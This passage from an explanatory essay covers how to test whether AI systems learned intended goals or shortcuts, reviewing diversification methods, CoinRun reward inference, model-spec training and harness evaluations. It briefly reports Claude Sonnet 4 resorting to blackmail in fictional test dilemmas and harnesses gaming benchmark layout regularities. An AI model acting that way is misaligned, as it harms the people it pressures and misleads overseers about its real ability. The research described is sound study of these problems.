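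Lee and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird on land. With two heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two ordinary networks, trained separately and combined, reached 34.8%, and using the extra labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. In the same kind of test, DivDis with four extra labels did better than two other methods with 128.

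DivDis's results on other datasets were less impressive. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a method whose settings the researchers chose using labels for the spurious feature. On the Camelyon17 hospital images it scored 90.4%, about the same as Eastwood and colleagues got from well-tuned ordinary training.

In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and a single extra label was enough to choose between the heads. The researchers wanted the network to classify by the vehicle, so they would label a zero joined to a truck as a truck. Someone who wanted it to classify by the digit would label the same image as a car and keep the other head. The method finds an image on which the two rules disagree, but a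 person who knows which rule they intend still has to label it.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the spurious rule was right on half of the unlabelled examples. D-BAT, a similar method that trains each new rule to contradict the previous one, worked best when the spurious rule was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from a method's best mixture, and by up to 20 points when the second-best type of network was used instead of the best. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement.

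These figures are a best case for the methods, because Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best of the rules found. If the intended rule isn't among those rules, questioning won't recover it. In the warehouse, unlabelled video from sites where the square is always beside the conveyor wouldn't help separate the two.

### One bit about a coin

A British company, Aligned AI, applied a similar idea to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. For their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no rewards. The company's algorithm, ACE, compared images from the new levels with the earlier ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the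 right-hand end.

A person can then look at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scores highly, and choose the right one. This answer is a single bit of information. The researchers trained the agent further with the chosen reward function, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
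| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

An agent that moved at random got the coin in over half the levels because the coin was often in its way. Ordinary training beat that rate by 3.6 percentage points, and ACE with one bit of feedback beat it by 16.2. The researchers describe a level in which the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. The ACE agent's goal therefore seems to have changed, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without a comparison agent trained on real rewards in such levels, it is unclear how many of those misses came from a lack of skill.

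The evidence comes from the company itself, and because ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't check from the paper how it produced the two candidates. Kahn (2023) reported the result in *Fortune* with the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing" and quoted only the company's founders. Benoit and colleagues tested published methods of the same general type, not ACE, so their results are a reason to expect that ACE is sensitive to the unlabelled levels, but not direct evidence of it.

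Kahn also describes ACE as testing the two objectives against the new data until it finds the one that fits, but in the experiment that produced the best score, a person chose between them. Levels without rewards could show that the coin and the right-hand end were in different places, but not which of them the designers cared about.

### Written intentions and the reasons behind them

Designers can also state their intention in words, as AI companies do at length for their chatbots. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In such a document, designers could, for example, treat a person's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that person values.

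Such a rule would settle whether some doubtful cues are legitimate. A tester who applied it wouldn't count a list as a formatting bias when the user had asked for one. But the rule wouldn't determine whether a list is welcome when the user only asks how to descale a kettle.

The word "ordinarily" matters too, because people often use a cue only to identify something else. Someone who tells a courier to deliver to the house with the red door doesn't want the parcel to go next door if the neighbours swap doors. An engineer who wrote "leave parcels on the yellow square" when the square was beside the conveyor may have meant the paint itself or the place it marked.

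Giving the reason for an instruction would clarify whether a cue is part of the goal. Suppose a robot is told, "Leave parcels on the yellow square, because the packers collect from wherever we paint it." The paint is then part of the goal. If the reason is instead "because the loading arm can reach it", the paint is only a landmark, and the robot should ignore it once the square is out of the arm's reach.

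Reasons can also help a model learn what its designers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

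The researchers got these explanations by giving the assistant extra instructions, which they removed before training. Those instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole gain. But a second dataset also suggests that the reasons help. In its conversations, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

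Kutasov and colleagues already knew that they didn't want blackmail. Their results are evidence that explanations help convey a settled intention, but they don't help designers who haven't yet decided what they intend. The results also concern ethical conduct in a limited set of invented scenarios, and the researchers acknowledge that other scenarios could still produce harmful behavior.

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, is closer to the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, because its training examples fitted two goals. They trained two models on documents about how each should behave, then trained both on the same conversations expressing preferences for certain cheeses. One model's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, the other's by pro-American values. Each model went on to apply the value from its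 own documents more widely, so the written explanation determined which goal the model learned from the shared examples.

It is less certain that such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments in which training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. The two studies used different models and documents, and neither set of results explains the other. Even if training on a written intention turns out not to work, writing it down is still useful because a tester can check the system against it.

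### A procedure for a doubtful cue

A test of a doubtful cue should go through these steps:

1. Describe the cue and its rivals.
2. Record whether each one is required, permitted or forbidden, and why, before anyone runs the test.
3. Check whether the training data separated them.
4. Change one at a time.
5. Add a condition in which the system can observe the consequences of its choice.
6. Report what the system relied on separately from the verdict.

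The description in step 1 needs careful wording, because "the yellow square" could refer to a colour, a shape, a patch of paint or a place. An agent that looks for yellow things and one that looks for squares would both seem to follow that description.

In step 2, a cue is required if the right answer depends on it, as when staff paint the drop zone. It is permitted if the system may use it as evidence until better evidence is available, and forbidden if it should make no difference. It helps to know whether the cue is a convention, a cause, a symptom, part of a combination or a companion, but that isn't enough to decide the category. For a cue that usually helps and sometimes misleads, the break-even calculation can show whether permitting it is worth the risk. If the designers can't agree on a category, the tester records that too.

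Step 3 affects how to interpret a failure. If the cue and its rival always went together in training, the system could not learn which one mattered, and the remedy is probably better data. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. If a system still follows the wrong cue after this kind of training, the problem is harder to fix.

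Step 4 is difficult because a change can alter the task itself or make it harder for any system. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems in a study of harnesses, the prompts, tools and code that surround a language model. A harness can improve its score by exploiting a regularity in the benchmark. For example, one benchmark uses questions about US Treasury bulletins, in which 95.2% of statements of units, such as "in millions", come just before a table. The task requires keeping track of units, but a rule to look just above the tables relies on the layout. New questions about the same documents wouldn't expose that rule.

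Their method searches for a change of format that removes as much of an improved harness's advantage as possible. Software checks that the questions, answers and supporting evidence are the same as before, and the researchers confirm the effect on fresh tasks. They also run the original harness under both formats and compute

lost gain = (improved − original, usual format) − (improved − original, changed format).

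If the new format simply makes the tasks harder overall, the two scores fall together and little of the gain is lost. On 21 programming tasks, changing the format cut one improved harness's gain from 8.57 percentage points to 3.81, while a harness developed with Zhu and colleagues' method kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. With so few tasks, the exact figures are uncertain. The checks also depend on someone having decided, in step 2, which parts of the format the task requires.

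A warehouse tester could make the same comparison by sending in a second robot explicitly programmed to follow yellow squares. If that robot can't find the repainted square either, the square is probably too hard to see.

Suppose the staff record these decisions before the test. Packers collect from any yellow square that the floor staff paint. The robot may head for the conveyor when it can't see a square. Shadows should make no difference. If a light shows that nobody is collecting, the robot should stop and call someone. Nobody has considered squares of another colour. The tester then gets these invented results, with 100 parcels in each condition:

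| Condition | Decision recorded beforehand | Where the parcels went | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout | Square required | 98 on the square, 2 in the aisle | Correct |
| Staff repaint the yellow square by the far door | Square required | 96 on the square, 3 beside the conveyor, 1 in the aisle | Correct |
| A new lamp moves the shelf's shadow off the square | Shadow forbidden | 97 on the square, 1 in the shadow, 2 in the aisle | No sign of a shortcut |
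| A dust sheet covers the square | Conveyor permitted | 91 beside the conveyor, 9 in the aisle | Acceptable |
| Staff paint the square by the far door blue instead of yellow | None | 8 on the square, 90 beside the conveyor, 2 in the aisle | Intention undetermined |
| After 10 parcels, a light shows that nobody is collecting | Stop and call someone | 100 on the square | Fault |

The robot clearly relies on yellow, since it put 96% of the yellow square's parcels by the far door but only 8% of the blue square's. The staff's decision about blue doesn't change that result, but it does determine whether the robot failed. If they decide that blue squares count, it did. If yellow is the only colour they will ever accept, the robot was right to ignore the blue square, and it was allowed to go to the conveyor.

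Without step 5, the tester would have missed the fault in the bottom row. Before concluding that the robot's goal is wrong, the tester should check that the robot can see the light and call someone. The table describes one trained robot, not the whole design.

### Deciding after the result is known

Suppose the staff discuss blue squares only after seeing the table. The manager, annoyed about the pile beside the conveyor, thinks blue obviously counts, while the engineer, who would have to retrain the robot, thinks it obviously doesn't. Each may sincerely believe that their own answer is what they wanted all along.

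Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only after a test has exposed a failure. They also describe developers as starting with a loose idea of the function they want and being surprised by what the system learned. Such developers can easily adjust their stated intention to fit the result.

The simplest protection is to ask for a verdict on every possible outcome before the test. For the blue square, the staff would say how they would judge the parcels going to the square, to the conveyor or somewhere else. If the test has already been run, the tester can describe the situation to colleagues who haven't seen the result and ask for their verdict.

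A judgement made after the test isn't always a rationalization. Nobody can list every case in advance, and a designer who had never thought about red school buses can still point to a reason that existed before the test, the safety of the children getting off. Imagining the opposite result can help identify a rationalization. If the engineer would have defended a robot that went to the blue square just as readily, the defence has little to do with what the engineer wanted.

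When designers change their minds for a good reason, the tester should keep the original record, add the new decision with its date, and apply it to a fresh test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the robot met the original standard or the designers changed the standard to fit the robot's behavior.

### Whose intention?

"The designers" may be several people who want different things. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, propose a way to test systems without first getting everyone to agree. They suggest that every claim to fairness should come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

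In one proposal, each interested party, such as developers, journalists, activists or people affected by the system, collects its own examples and sets a pass mark in advance. A test can consist of one example if a single mistake of that kind would be unacceptable. The developers publish whether the system passed each test instead of combining the results into one score. Some parties can keep their examples private so that developers can't train on them.

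For the parcel robot, the packers might require it to put at least 95 of 100 parcels on a repainted square, and the safety officer might require that no parcel ever blocks a fire exit. A robot could pass both tests until someone paints a square in front of the exit. If the packers count that square as the right destination and the safety officer counts it as a wrong one, no robot can pass both tests there. The robot fails because the staff disagree about where the parcels should go, and retraining it won't resolve that disagreement.

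Such conflicts can be about the label itself. Lopez-Paz and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers could count a person as reoffending when the police arrest them again, but an arrest isn't the same as an offence. The same prediction could be right on a test labelled by arrests and wrong on one labelled by actual offences. Publishing both results, rather than a single accuracy figure, makes the choice of goal visible.

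The proposal has some weaknesses as a test for shortcuts. Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow only real examples, because a hostile party could invent artificial ones to make any system fail. This rule allows a real warehouse with a repainted square but excludes a picture of a cat with elephant skin, and many cues can be separated only in artificial cases like that picture. The parties could relax the rule for artificial cases they all accept as fair. Someone also has to decide who counts as an interested party, and a party could block any system by setting an impossible pass mark. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately offer no formula for settling such problems and leave them to discussion between the parties.

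Sometimes nobody has a view about what was intended, as may be true of the maze with the gem and the line. Its builders can then leave the question open while the agent stays in the maze. A company that wants to send its robot to a site with blue squares has to decide first, and it should record the decision as new because it had no earlier intention on the matter.
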